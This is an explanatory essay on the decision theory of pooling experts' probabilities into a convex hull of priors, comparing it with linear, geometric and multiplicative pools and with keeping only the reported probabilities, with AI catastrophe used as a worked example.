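# The convex hull of expert probabilities as a set of priors for catastrophic risk

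## How a panel's probabilities become a set of priors

In decision theory, a prior is the probability function a person starts from before getting further evidence. A set of priors, also called a credal set or ambiguity set, is a collection of such functions, all of which the person treats as admissible. One way to build the set is to ask a panel of experts for their probabilities, keep every answer, and add every weighted average of the answers. The result is the convex hull of the panel's probabilities.

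The method is an option when experts disagree widely and counting past cases cannot settle the question. This is normally true of catastrophes that have never happened, such as human extinction caused by artificial intelligence. Theorists disagree about whether a cautious decision-maker should build her set of priors this way. The choice of method matters because two methods applied to the same panel can lead to opposite decisions.

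### One probability, one decision

A probability here is a degree of belief, and the usual way to pin it down is through betting. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, credit the philosopher Frank Ramsey with the first account, in 1926, of how such degrees of belief can be recovered from a person's choices. Elkin (2021), in *Regret Averse Opinion Aggregation*, follows a version by the statistician Bruno de Finetti, on which a person's probability for an event is her fair price for a bet that pays one unit if the event occurs. An expert who puts an event at 5% would pay up to $5 for a ticket worth $100 if it happens, and would sell the same ticket for $5 or more. (With extinction nobody would be left to cash the ticket, so the price is only a way of expressing how strongly the expert believes in it.)

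Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is. An act leads to different outcomes in different states of the world, and its expected utility is the average of their utilities, each weighted by the probability of its state:

EU(f) = Σ P(s) × u(f(s)), summed over all states s.

Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, illustrates expected utility with a trip to the beach that is worth 2 in cold weather, 3 in warm and 6 in hot. If the probabilities are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the trip has an expected utility of 4. Under the standard theory, people should choose the act with the highest expected utility.

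Suppose a catastrophe has probability p, and a decision-maker can buy a safeguard that halves p and costs 20% of what the catastrophe would cost. If the loss from the catastrophe counts as 1, doing nothing has an expected utility of −p, and buying the safeguard has an expected utility of −0.2 − p/2. Buying is therefore better only if p is above 40%. If p is 5%, the safeguard reduces the expected loss by 0.025 but costs 0.2.

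All this assumes that the decision-maker has a single value for p. Suppose instead that she has asked four experts, who answered 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 20%. The highest answer is two hundred times the lowest, but all four experts would turn the safeguard down. Then a fifth expert says 90%, and at that probability the safeguard is well worth buying. She could combine the five answers into one number and proceed as before. The argument against doing so goes back to a puzzle about urns.

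### Ellsberg's urns

Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that anyone whose choices satisfy a short list of postulates acts as if she were maximising expected utility under a single probability function. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg described a situation in which many sensible people break these postulates on purpose. There are two urns, each with 100 balls. Urn I holds red and black balls in a ratio the chooser knows nothing about. Urn II holds 50 red and 50 black. A correct bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn wins $100.

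Most people do not care which colour they bet on within a single urn, but they would rather bet on Urn II than on Urn I, whichever colour they are betting on. No probabilities fit those choices. If preferring Urn II for red means that red from Urn I has a probability below one half, the same is true of black from Urn I. The two probabilities would then add up to less than one, although every ball in the urn is red or black.

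Ellsberg put the question to colleagues, some of them eminent, and gave them time to think, but he did not run a controlled experiment. A number of them, including Savage himself when Ellsberg last asked him, kept their choices after seeing the conflict with the postulates. The preference was strong enough that many people still chose Urn II for a bet on red when it held 49 red balls and 51 black.

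Urn I has what Ellsberg called ambiguity, and Urn II does not. He meant a lack of confidence in any one estimate of the odds, which may come from thin evidence or equally from plentiful evidence that conflicts. One outward sign he listed is that "expressed expectations of different individuals differ widely". A panel whose experts give widely different probabilities shows this sign, and in that respect it resembles Urn I. The parallel is imperfect because the set-up of the problem limits what Urn I may hold, while the limits on a panel's answers depend on who was on the panel.

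In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a 1986 working paper published in 1989, the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler developed a theory that explains the puzzle. A person who has too little information about Urn I to form a single prior considers a set of priors. Because she dislikes uncertainty, she values each bet by its lowest expected utility over the set. If the set includes every possible mix of balls, a bet on either colour from Urn I has no chance of winning in the worst case, while the same bet on Urn II has an even chance. She therefore prefers Urn II for both colours.

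Machina and Siniscalchi review half a century of experiments, most of which confirm that people are averse to unknown odds. Students show this aversion, and so do actuaries, insurance underwriters and executives. They also report that it is much weaker when people price each bet separately instead of comparing two bets side by side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) cites experiments in which the aversion was less common than its fame suggests. It also cites a rival explanation, which is that people suspect a trick when offered a bet on an urn with unknown contents.

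In *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, Jabarian and Lazarus (2022) gave a nationally representative sample of 708 Americans a choice, with real money at stake, between an option with known odds and one whose odds were unknown but always better. 55% took the known odds. Someone who judges options by their worst case would never do that, because an option that is better under every prior also has a better worst case. These subjects seem to have disliked ambiguity for its own sake, so their behaviour is poor evidence that people hold a set of priors and judge options by the worst one.

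The better argument for a set of priors is that the evidence does not support the precision of a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of how strongly a reasonable person should believe that the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080. Someone might say 0.75 but have no good reason to prefer it to 0.7497. On this view, even a perfect reasoner might lack a precise probability, because more computing power would not supply the missing information.

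### From separate answers to a hull

A mixture of several probability functions is a weighted average of them, with weights that are never negative and that sum to one. The convex hull of a panel's functions P₁, …, Pₙ is the set of all their mixtures:

C = { w₁P₁ + … + wₙPₙ : every wᵢ ≥ 0 and w₁ + … + wₙ = 1 }.

The convex hull contains each expert's own probability function, since one expert may have all the weight. It is the smallest set that contains the experts' functions and every mixture of them.

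For a single event, the convex hull of the answers 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 20% is the whole interval from 0.1% to 20%. No weighted average of the four can fall outside that interval, and mixing the two extreme answers alone can produce every number within it. For instance, giving a little over half the weight to the expert at 0.1% and the rest to the expert at 20% produces 10%, so 10% is in the set even though nobody on the panel gave that answer. The answers of 1% and 5% have no effect on the interval. Adding the fifth expert stretches it to run from 0.1% to 90%. That is a near-vacuous interval, close to the vacuous interval from 0 to 1, which excludes no probability.

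Elkin reads the lower end of the interval as the most a group should pay for a bet and the upper end as the least for which it should sell one. For a ticket that pays $100 if the bet wins, the panel of four would buy at 10 cents or less, sell at $20 or more, and do neither at prices in between. After the fifth expert joins, the panel would not sell for less than $90.

An interval is not enough when there are several events, or one event with more than two possible outcomes. Buchak supposes that one weather forecaster gives cold, warm and hot weather probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, while another gives 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Each forecast is a point in a triangle, because the three probabilities must sum to one, and the hull of the two points is the straight line between them. A third forecaster would normally turn the line into a smaller triangle inside the first, and further ones would make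 it a many-sided figure with experts' reports at its corners. A report that is a mixture of the others lies inside the figure or on an edge and does not change the hull. With more than three possible outcomes, the figure has more dimensions.

Replacing such a figure with one interval for each outcome would be a mistake. In the weather case, the intervals are 0.1 to 0.3 for cold, 0.3 to 0.5 for warm and 0.2 to 0.6 for hot. The combination 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 fits all three intervals and sums to one, but it is not a mixture of the two forecasts. Both forecasters put warm weather exactly 0.2 above cold, so every mixture does too, but the intervals don't preserve that difference. For a similar reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia warns against treating lower and upper probabilities as a full account of what someone believes.

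### Choosing by the worst case

The rule that Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed has the name maxmin expected utility. It values an act f at its lowest expected utility over the set of priors C, and it picks the act for which that value is highest:

V(f) = min EU_P(f), taken over all P in C.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person's preferences satisfy five conditions exactly when some utility function and some closed, convex set of priors represent them under this rule. The set is unique if the person prefers at least one act to another. Three of the conditions are routine consistency conditions. The fourth says that someone who prefers one act to another still prefers it after both are mixed, in the same proportion, with the same sure outcome. The fifth, uncertainty aversion, says that if two acts are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. For example, someone who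 tosses a fair coin to decide whether to bet on red or black from Urn I has an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so the mixture protects her in a way that neither bet does alone.

But the set C in this theorem comes from one person's preferences, and the proof does not involve experts. Replacing C with the convex hull of a panel's probabilities is a further step that needs its own justification.

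For the safeguard, the calculation needs only a few values of p.

| Expected utility | p = 0.1% | p = 20% | p = 40% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −0.001 | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.90 |
| Buy the safeguard | −0.2005 | −0.30 | −0.40 | −0.65 |

Both acts get steadily worse as p rises, so the worst case for each is the highest report. With four experts that is 20%. Doing nothing then scores −0.20 and the safeguard −0.30, so a decision-maker who follows maxmin declines the safeguard. With the fifth expert the highest report is 90%, the scores become −0.90 and −0.65, and she buys it, with the first four reports no longer affecting her choice. An equal-weighted average of the panel rises much less, from about 6.5% to about 23%. Both figures are below the 40% at which the two acts score equally, so a decision-maker who uses the average declines the safeguard both times.

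Ellsberg thought that this kind of caution would often favour the status quo, because the expected values of familiar actions tend to vary little across reasonable priors. Here it favours the safeguard, because the expected value of doing nothing varies more with p.

Maxmin gives no weight to anything except the worst case. A milder rule, alpha-maxmin, also takes in the best:

V(f) = α × min EU_P(f) + (1 − α) × max EU_P(f), over all P in C.

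The rule is maxmin at α = 1, and lower values of α give more weight to the best case. Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2004) supplied axioms for the rule in *Differentiating ambiguity and ambiguity attitude*. Buchak attaches α to the best case instead, so her α of 0.25 is 0.75 here. With five experts, a decision-maker using the rule buys the safeguard if α is above roughly 0.44. With four experts, she refuses the safeguard at every α, since the whole interval lies below 40%.

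Ellsberg instead proposed combining the worst case with the person's best estimate, giving the estimate more weight the more confident she is in it. If her best estimate is the 23% average of the five reports, she buys the safeguard unless that weight is about 0.75 or more, so the fifth expert's answer still determines her choice even when she has a fair amount of trust in the average.

A set of priors can also be used without a worst-case rule. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* describes two standards of rational choice that use the same set. Choosing one act over another meets the stricter standard only if the chosen act's expected utility is at least as high under every prior. It meets the looser standard if the chosen act's minimum expected utility is at least as high. Refusing the safeguard meets both standards with four experts. With five, neither act does at least as well as the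 other under every prior, so buying the safeguard meets only the looser standard.

### Who would use such a set, and the alternatives

Buchak writes for donors and aid agencies, who may have to choose between a health programme with good known odds and an attempt to make nuclear annihilation slightly less likely. Elkin begins with an agricultural committee chairman who asks a group of economists how likely a food price index is to pass a certain level, and gets different answers. Insurers face the problem when they price a risk with no claims history, as do government departments deciding whether to pay for protection against something that has never happened.

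Any of them could respond to a divided panel in at least five ways:

- Adopt the hull, with every report and every mixture of the reports; the arguments for it include several formal conditions that it satisfies.
- Keep only the reported probabilities, which for the panel of four means four numbers and nothing between them.
- Use a narrower set, for example by allowing only a limited set of weights on the experts, so that no single one of them can have all the weight.
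- Settle on one number, most simply a linear pool, which is a single weighted average with fixed weights.
- Use no number at all, and choose on grounds that do not require a probability for the catastrophe.

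## The case for the hull and what it preserves

Much of the philosophical case for adopting the hull comes from Isaac Levi, a philosopher at Columbia University. In *Consensus as shared agreement and outcome of inquiry*, Levi (1985) distinguished the consensus a group reaches at the end of an inquiry, after gathering evidence and arguing over it, from the consensus its members need at the beginning. His argument for sets of priors concerns the consensus at the beginning, which is the common ground that lets members inquire together without anyone taking for granted what another member disputes.

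### Common ground

The idea is easiest to see with plain beliefs. Suppose three engineers investigating a leaking dam all believe that the concrete is sound, but two blame the foundations and the third blames the drains. They can keep the belief about the concrete and suspend judgement on the rest. This shared position commits them to less than any of them believes, so neither explanation starts with an advantage.

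The meaning of suspending judgement is less obvious for probabilities, since a degree of belief is not true or false. People use probabilities to work out the expected utility of their options, so for Levi, suspending judgement between two probability functions means treating both as permissible for that purpose. The group rules a function out only if every member rules it out. The four panel members in the previous section put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 20%. None of them puts it below 0.1% or above 20%, so the group can exclude everything outside that range.

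A linear pool does not give common ground of this kind. The equal-weighted average of the four answers is about 6.5%, a number that every panel member rejects. They may all agree to use it, but for Levi that would be a settlement reached through "voting, bargaining or some other psychological or social process". He also thought that nobody should move directly from her own view to a rival she currently rules out. She should first widen her position until it leaves both views open, then let evidence narrow it. Moving from one probability function to a set that contains it widens her position in this way, which a group cannot do if it insists on a single number.

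All four experts reject 10%, just as they reject 6.5%. If the group rules out whatever all its members rule out, it should rule out 10% and every other mixture that no expert reported. Stewart and Ojea Quintana raise this problem while defending Levi's approach in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities* (2018). They reply with a passage from his 1980 book *The Enterprise of Knowledge*, where he wrote that mixtures have "all the earmarks of potential resolutions of the conflict". People who suspend judgement between rival views should not rule out ways they might later settle the dispute. The tutorial *Sets of Probability Distributions and Independence* similarly describes the hull as the set of permissible resolutions of a conflict among probability functions.

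This reply changes the principle, because the group set out to discard what everyone rejects and now keeps some numbers that everyone rejects, on the grounds that its members might come to accept them. The reply also needs a reason why weighted averages count as potential resolutions and other compromises do not. A theorem by Stewart and Ojea Quintana, discussed below, provides part of that reason.

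Levi wrote that the mere fact that someone disagrees is insufficient grounds for opening one's mind. His argument is for people who have already decided to look for a shared starting point, and Stewart and Ojea Quintana add that a group may not want one with somebody it considers badly informed. But a government department reading a survey of experts is not a party to their dispute. Stewart and Ojea Quintana say that an outside decision-maker could also use the hull, but they distinguish finding common ground from treating opinions as evidence. An outsider who treats the experts' opinions as evidence should update her own prior on them, and she can allow for some experts knowing less than others. Levi's argument therefore supports the hull for a department only if it wants a position that all the experts could share.

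Levi also thought that the evidence may not warrant a single number, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*. That view does apply to outsiders, but it only supports using some set of priors and doesn't determine which set.

### Prices that no member regrets

Elkin argues for the hull by considering how a group's members would judge the group's bets. Suppose two experts, Ann and Ben, give a catastrophe probabilities of 5% and 20% respectively. A ticket that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens is then worth $5 to Ann and $20 to Ben.

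To an expert with probability p, buying a ticket that pays 1 unit at price u has an expected value of p − u, and not buying it has an expected value of zero. Selling the ticket at that price has an expected value of u − p. Elkin defines an expert's regret as the amount she expects the group to lose by trading:

regret at buying = max(u − p, 0)

regret at selling = max(p − u, 0)

His criterion, No Regrets, requires both amounts to be zero for every member when the group buys at the highest price it would pay and sells at the lowest price it would accept.

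With an equal-weighted linear pool, Ann and Ben's group has a probability of 12.5% and will buy or sell the ticket at $12.50. Ann expects the group to lose $7.50 if it buys at that price, and Ben expects it to lose $7.50 if it sells. Other weights change the price, but at any price strictly between $5 and $20, Ann still regrets buying and Ben still regrets selling. If Ann has all the weight, the price is $5 and nobody regrets buying, but Ben's regret at selling rises to $15. Ann is then a dictator, meaning that her opinion is always the group's.

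With the hull, the group buys at $5 or less and sells at $20 or more. Neither expert thinks $5 is too much to pay or $20 is too little to accept, so all the regrets are zero. *Convex Imprecise Previsions* also treats the lowest expert valuation as a prudent way to pool opinions, and it allows a cautious buyer to subtract a further margin from a distrusted expert's valuation.

Members feel this regret before anyone knows how the bet will turn out. Elkin gives the everyday example of a couple buying a used car that one partner thinks is worth $10,000 and the other thinks is worth $6,000. They compromise on an offer of $8,000, and the second partner regrets it as soon as they make it. Under Elkin's rule they would have offered at most $6,000.

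As evidence that people care about such things, Elkin cites experiments published by Weaver and Frederick in 2012. People who had heard that a box of sweets cost $4 at a cinema wanted $2.88 on average to give one up, but would pay only $1.54 to get one. Weaver and Frederick attribute this kind of gap to a dislike of bad deals. Elkin leaves open whether groups behave the same way, but he cites a 2007 study by Keller, Sarin and Sounderpandian in which pairs of people offered less than individuals did for a bet on an urn with unknown contents, and also had a wider gap between their buying and selling prices. These experiments show how people trade, but they do not show how a group should combine its members' probabilities.

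Missed opportunities are a more serious difficulty. Suppose the group declines a ticket offered for $10. By the same arithmetic as before, Ben values the ticket at $20, so he already expects the group to be $10 worse off for having declined. Elkin thinks the criterion can ignore regret over declined bets because people feel it only after they learn the outcome, but Ben expects the loss before then. Using the hull protects members from trades they think are bad, but the group has to give up some trades that other members favor.

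No Regrets is also easy to satisfy. A group that adopted the vacuous interval would buy the ticket only if it were free and sell it only for the full $100, and nobody would regret either. Elkin therefore needs a separate condition, boundedness, to keep the group's probabilities within the range of its members' reports. Because No Regrets concerns only the lowest and highest reports, a set containing just those reports satisfies it as well as the hull does. Elkin says he includes the mixtures for mathematical convenience, and he offers the plain collection of reports as an alternative.

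### What an average hides

A similar worry about averages comes up in debates over the precautionary principle, the idea that policymakers should act against a harm even when the science is uncertain. The philosopher Martin Peterson treats it as a principle about what to believe. He includes in it an ecumenical principle, under which policymakers should consider every expert view and not only the most influential ones. Peterson opposes combining the experts' probabilities because the result would look more precise than it is. He instead proposes rules for plain belief. A policymaker must believe a claim if every expert does, may believe it if at least some do, and must not believe it if none do.

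Elkin (2021), in *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, agrees with Peterson about averages but not about his rules. Peterson's second rule lets a policymaker side with the most influential experts and disregard the rest, which the ecumenical principle forbids. In Elkin's example, two equally reliable medical experts give probabilities of 0.3 and 0.9 that a treatment reduces COVID-19 symptoms. A policymaker who sees only the average, 0.6, cannot tell that the experts disagree, since two experts who both answered 0.6 would produce the same average. She would also conclude that the treatment is more likely to work than not, although one expert thinks the opposite.

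Elkin would have her adopt both probabilities, which gives her a minimum of 30% and a maximum of 90%. His rule keeps only those two values, so it strictly supports using the experts' reports alone rather than their hull, though the hull has the same limits. He defers the question of how she should choose an act but suggests maxmin as one precautionary rule. The example shows that an average on its own leaves out something a cautious policymaker needs, but she could still use an average if she asked for the individual answers too.

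### Formal tests for a pooling rule

Since the 1960s, statisticians and philosophers have studied which ways of combining probabilities satisfy which formal conditions. They wrote most of these conditions for rules that return a single probability function. Stewart and Ojea Quintana restated them for rules that return a set and proved which ones the hull satisfies. For example, suppose that Ann and Ben also give probabilities for a pandemic catastrophe, and that at most one of the two catastrophes will happen.

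| | AI catastrophe | Pandemic catastrophe | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5% | 4% | 91% |
| Ben | 20% | 1% | 79% |

**Dependence only on the reports for the event.** The group's probabilities for an event should depend only on what its members say about that event, by the same rule for every event. The hull meets this condition because each mixture in it assigns every event a weighted average of the experts' probabilities for that event. For an AI catastrophe, the hull gives 5% to 20%. If Ben raised his probability for a pandemic to 10% and lowered "neither" to 70%, the interval for AI would not change.

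The geometric pool, a common alternative to the linear pool, does not satisfy this condition. It raises each expert's probability for an outcome to the power of that expert's weight, multiplies the results together, and rescales these products so that they sum to one across outcomes. Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling* (2024), give the example of two forecasters, Rodrigo and Stefan, who both put the chance of no rain at one half. Rodrigo gives heavy rain 1/6 and light rain 1/3, while Stefan gives heavy rain 1/3 and light rain 1/6. With equal weights, their geometric pool puts the chance of no rain at about 51.5%. It would have been exactly one half if they had considered only "rain" and "no rain", so the pooled chance of no rain depends on their disagreement about what kind of rain to expect.

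**Preservation of zeros.** If every expert gives an event a probability of zero, so should the group. Suppose Ann and Ben both give zero to a collision with a particular asteroid. Every weighted average of their probabilities is zero, so the hull contains only zero for the collision. Stewart and Ojea Quintana derive this condition from the previous one. Every expert gives an impossible event probability zero, and so must the group. Any other event to which every expert gives zero has the same reports as the impossible event, so the rule must also assign it zero.

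Whether a group should want this property is debatable. It fits Levi's idea of common ground, since the experts agree that the event will not happen. But Bayesian updating cannot raise a probability of zero, so a panel that wrongly assigned zero to an unprecedented catastrophe could never correct its mistake by updating.

**Marginalisation.** It should not matter whether the group pools opinions about a detailed list of events and then reads off the ones it cares about, or drops the detail first and pools what is left. Someone who wants to know the chance of any catastrophe can add up each expert's figures first, which gives 9% for Ann and 21% for Ben, and then take the interval between them. Or she can form the hull of the two full functions and do the addition inside each mixture. She gets 9% to 21% both ways. (Adding the ends of the separate intervals for AI and pandemics would give 6%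 to 24%, which is wrong, because no mixture combines the lowest figure for one with the lowest for the other.)

Stewart and Ojea Quintana prove that marginalisation is equivalent to a slightly weaker form of the first condition, which allows the rule to differ from one event to another. The weaker condition implies marginalisation because dropping detail does not change each expert's probability for an event, so a rule that uses only those probabilities must give the same answer. Conversely, if marginalisation holds, one can drop all the detail except whether the event happens without changing the group's answer. That leaves only the experts' probabilities for the event, so the answer can depend only on them.

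Kyburg and Pittarelli, in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (1992), think that marginalisation is a defect. They imagine someone who consults two professors and, suspecting that many professors are eccentric, also asks them whether Richard Nixon is an extraterrestrial. If either professor gives this a positive probability, the questioner will not take that professor's other answers seriously. A pooling rule that satisfies marginalisation does not use the extra answer when it combines opinions on the real question. The objection is about weighted averages, but it also applies to the hull, since a bizarre answer to one question does not reduce an expert's effect on the others. Anyone who uses the hull therefore has to screen the panel beforehand.

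The hull preserves unanimity, the principle that if all the experts have the same probability function, the group should have it too. Any mixture of identical functions is that same function, so the hull contains nothing else. Unanimity also holds for individual events. If Ann and Ben both gave an AI catastrophe 5%, the interval for that event would contain only 5%, whatever they thought about pandemics.

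Unanimity is less attractive when experts know different things. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a case from the philosopher David Christensen in which a doctor is 97% confident that a dose is right and an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident. The colleague's opinion seems to give the doctor reason to be more confident, but the hull of their two probabilities goes no higher than 97%. Similarly, if two experts each reached 5% from separate warning signs, their combined evidence might justify a probability well above 5%.

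### Learning before or after pooling

External Bayesianity requires a group to reach the same result whether its members update on shared evidence and then pool their probabilities, or pool first and then update. When the pooled result is a set, updating means applying Bayes' rule to every probability function in it.

Suppose Ann and Ben see a warning sign. They agree that it had an 80% chance of appearing if an AI catastrophe is coming and a 20% chance if not. Ann's probability of catastrophe rises from 5% to about 17.4%, and Ben's from 20% to 50%. If they pool after updating, their interval runs from 17.4% to 50%. If they pool first, their interval runs from 5% to 20%, and updating every number in it also gives 17.4% to 50%.

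An equal-weighted linear pool fails the same test. Averaging the experts' probabilities before updating on the warning sign gives 12.5%, which the update raises to 36.4%. Updating each expert's probability first gives 17.4% and 50%, which average to 33.7%.

The proof for the hull also explains why the linear pool fails. When someone updates a mixture, the result is a mixture of the updated functions, but with new weights:

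new weight of expert i = wᵢLᵢ / (w₁L₁ + … + wₙLₙ)

Here Lᵢ is the probability that expert i gave the evidence before seeing it. It is 23% for Ann and 32% for Ben, so updating changes equal weights to roughly 42% and 58%. A linear pool has fixed weights, so it gives the wrong result when they should shift. The hull contains the mixtures for every possible weighting, so a shift never leads outside it. Stewart and Ojea Quintana also show that every mixture of the updated functions comes from updating some mixture of the original ones, so updating the hull gives the same set as taking the hull of the updated functions.

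Their companion paper, *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning* (Stewart and Ojea Quintana 2017), collects reasons for caring about the order of learning and pooling. Albert Madansky, who introduced the condition in 1964, observed that a group that satisfies it will look to outsiders like a single Bayesian. Others have shown that a group that violates it may accept a series of bets over time that is certain to lose money. Someone could also manipulate such a group by choosing when to release information.

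Elkin and Pettigrew are less sure that the condition is desirable. In their example, Daniel and Fang are equally good judges of horses. Daniel thinks it very likely that a horse called Sugar won yesterday, and Fang thinks it very unlikely. They then read in the paper that she won. Daniel now has the better record, so it seems natural to give his opinion about today's race more weight than before. The weights in a linear pool have to change in just this way for the group to update correctly, so the change is not by itself an objection to linear pooling. The hull has no weights, so Daniel's success doesn't give his opinion any more influence on it.

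External Bayesianity also assumes that the experts agree on the likelihood of the evidence. Suppose Ben thinks that the warning sign means nothing and would appear half the time whether or not a catastrophe is coming. He stays at 20% while Ann moves to 17.4%, and there is no shared likelihood to apply to the interval from 5% to 20%. The group can avoid this problem by asking both experts about the sign in advance, so that their probability functions cover the sign as well as the catastrophe. Both then learn the same event, which Stewart and Ojea Quintana point out is a special case of a shared likelihood, and the interval is 17.4% to 20% whether the group pools before or after updating. A survey that asks only for the probability of catastrophe does not collect the necessary judgments about the sign. If the group kept one interval for the catastrophe and another for the strength of the evidence,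 it might combine Ann's 5% with Ben's view of the sign, or Ben's 20% with Ann's view, and get anything from 5% to 50%.

Evidence can change probabilities without making any event certain. Someone who glimpses a coat by candlelight, for example, may become more confident that it is blue without being sure. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases, which changes the probability of each colour but keeps all probabilities conditional on a colour the same. If the experts agree on how strongly the glimpse favours each colour over the others, applying this rule to every prior in the hull gives the hull of the experts' updated probabilities. This may not hold if they agree only on the new probabilities of the colours.

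For example, suppose one expert gives E a probability of 90% and is sure that A will happen if and only if E does. Another gives E only 10% and is sure that A will happen if and only if E does not. Both give A 90%. If both move E to 50%, each gives A 50%. But the equal mixture of their original functions already gives E 50%, so it does not change and still gives A 90%.

**Irrelevance.** If every expert thinks that learning B would not change the probability of A, then learning B should not change the group's probabilities for A. For example, if Ann and Ben both think that next year's wheat harvest has no bearing on an AI catastrophe, news of the harvest should leave their interval at 5% to 20%. Stewart and Ojea Quintana prove this from external Bayesianity. By that property, updating the hull on the harvest gives the same set as updating Ann's and Ben's probabilities and then forming the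 hull. Neither expert's probability changes, so the interval stays the same.

### Why no single number passes all the tests

No standard single-number pool satisfies unanimity, marginalisation and external Bayesianity together, as the decision theorist Robert Nau noted in 2002. This is because the first two properties leave only linear pools, which external Bayesianity rules out.

Marginalisation means that the group's probability for an event is given by a formula applied to the members' probabilities for that event, though the formula may differ between events. Unanimity adds that the group gives an event probability zero when every member does. If events A and B cannot both happen, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities, both for each member and for the group. The formula for "A or B", applied to the members' sums, must therefore equal the formula for A applied to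 their probabilities for A, plus the formula for B applied to their probabilities for B. When every member gives B probability zero, the formula for B gives zero, so the formula for "A or B" must agree with the formula for A. Repeating this step shows that all the events share one formula.

An additive formula that never gives a negative result must be a weighted sum, and unanimity makes the weights add up to one, so the pool is linear. McConway proved a version of this result in 1981, as did Lehrer and Wagner, for cases with at least three mutually exclusive events. Linear pools generally violate external Bayesianity unless one expert has all the weight, so only a dictatorship meets all the conditions.

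*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports the same clash between marginalisation and external Bayesianity. It also reports a more basic objection from the statisticians Dennis Lindley, Christian Genest and James Zidek, who criticised the use of such tests on the ground that a pooled opinion does not belong to any one person, so it need not behave like one person's probabilities. If they are right, the linear pool's failures and the hull's successes on these tests both matter less.

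Some of these properties are easy to satisfy. A rule that ignored the experts and always returned every possible probability function would satisfy marginalisation and, if the evidence ruled out no outcome, external Bayesianity. It would fail unanimity and the preservation of zeros. The result for the hull is interesting because the hull satisfies all four.

The argument about sums also leads to a theorem that supports Levi. Stewart and Ojea Quintana prove that, with at least three mutually exclusive events, weighted averages are the only averaging formulas that a group can apply one event at a time and still get a proper probability function whatever its members report. The hull is the set of all the results these formulas can give. Geometric averages are excluded because the separate results do not generally sum to one. The theorem gives some reason to treat weighted averages as the potential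 resolutions of a conflict, though it will not persuade anyone who doubts that a compromise should work one event at a time.

### What the hull loses

The hull fails individualwise Bayesianity, which requires that if one member learns something privately before the group pools, the result is the same as if the whole group had learned it. Suppose Ann and Ben both start at 20%, and only Ben sees a warning sign. He moves to 50%, so the hull runs from 20% to 50%. If both had seen the sign, the hull would be just 50%.

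Stewart and Ojea Quintana think this is appropriate, because information that only Ben has is not common ground. That seems right for a group seeking a neutral starting point. It is less suitable for someone who consults a panel because its members know different things, and who wants Ben's discovery to count in full. The multiplicative pool is meant for that situation. It multiplies the experts' probabilities by each other and by the values of a fixed reference function, then rescales the results. It passes this test but fails unanimity. If two experts both say 20% and the reference function gives both outcomes equal weight, the pooled figure is about 5.9%.

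The hull also fails to preserve stochastic independence. Two events are independent under a probability function if the probability of both is the product of their separate probabilities. Even when two events are independent under every expert's probability function, they are dependent under some mixtures of those functions. The hull does preserve irrelevance, because irrelevance is a property of the set as a whole. Learning whether one event occurred can change the probability that a particular mixture gives to the other, but the range of probabilities across the set stays the same.

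The table compares five ways of combining a panel's answers. It excludes pools that give one expert all the weight, and "no" means the property does not hold in general.

| Property | Linear pool | Geometric pool | Multiplicative pool | Hull | Reports only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends only on the reports for the event | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Preserves zeros | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
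| Marginalisation | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unanimity (identical functions) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| External Bayesianity | No | Yes | Only when the evidence is an event that all learn for certain | Yes | Yes |
| One member's private learning carries over | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Preserves irrelevance | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Preserves stochastic independence | No | No | No | No | Yes |
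| No Regrets | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The last column is for a set that contains only the experts' own probability functions. Stewart and Ojea Quintana's Proposition 7 states that this set satisfies every condition they prove for the hull and also preserves stochastic independence. The proof is that each condition already holds for a single expert's function, and the set contains no mixtures that could break it.

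The formal conditions are a reason to prefer a set of priors to a single number but, if anything, they favour the bare reports over the hull. Stewart and Ojea Quintana accept this and say that they work with the hull because convexity is customary and they do not yet feel compelled to give it up. They add that some decision rules give the same results for a convex set as for its corners. Under other rules the choice can matter, and the case for adding the mixtures then depends on Levi's claim that they are potential resolutions of the conflict.

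## The case for keeping only probabilities that somebody holds

The set of probabilities the experts actually reported meets the formal conditions at least as well as the hull does. Some theorists argue that adding mixtures is harmful, because a mixture can contradict something every expert on the panel believes. Their main example is a shared belief that two events are independent.

### A link that neither expert accepts

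Suppose two experts each treat an AI catastrophe and an engineered pandemic as independent. The first gives each event a probability of 2%, and the second gives each 40%. Each expert multiplies their own two probabilities to get the probability that both events will happen.

| | AI catastrophe | Pandemic | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 2% | 2% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
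| Second expert | 40% | 40% | 16% | 16% |
| Equal mixture | 21% | 21% | 8.02% | 4.41% |

Someone who adopted the equal mixture would think the double catastrophe almost twice as likely as it would be if the two catastrophes were independent. News of a pandemic would raise her probability of an AI catastrophe from 21% to about 38%, and news that there would be no pandemic would lower it to about 16%. Both experts think such news should not change the probability of an AI catastrophe.

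The size of the discrepancy follows from a short calculation. If the first expert has weight w, and the experts' probabilities are a₁ and a₂ for one event and b₁ and b₂ for the other, then under the mixture

P(both) − P(A) × P(B) = w(1 − w)(a₁ − a₂)(b₁ − b₂).

Here that is 0.25 × 0.38 × 0.38, or 3.61 percentage points. The right-hand side is nonzero whenever both experts have some weight and they disagree about both events, so every such mixture of their opinions makes the events dependent.

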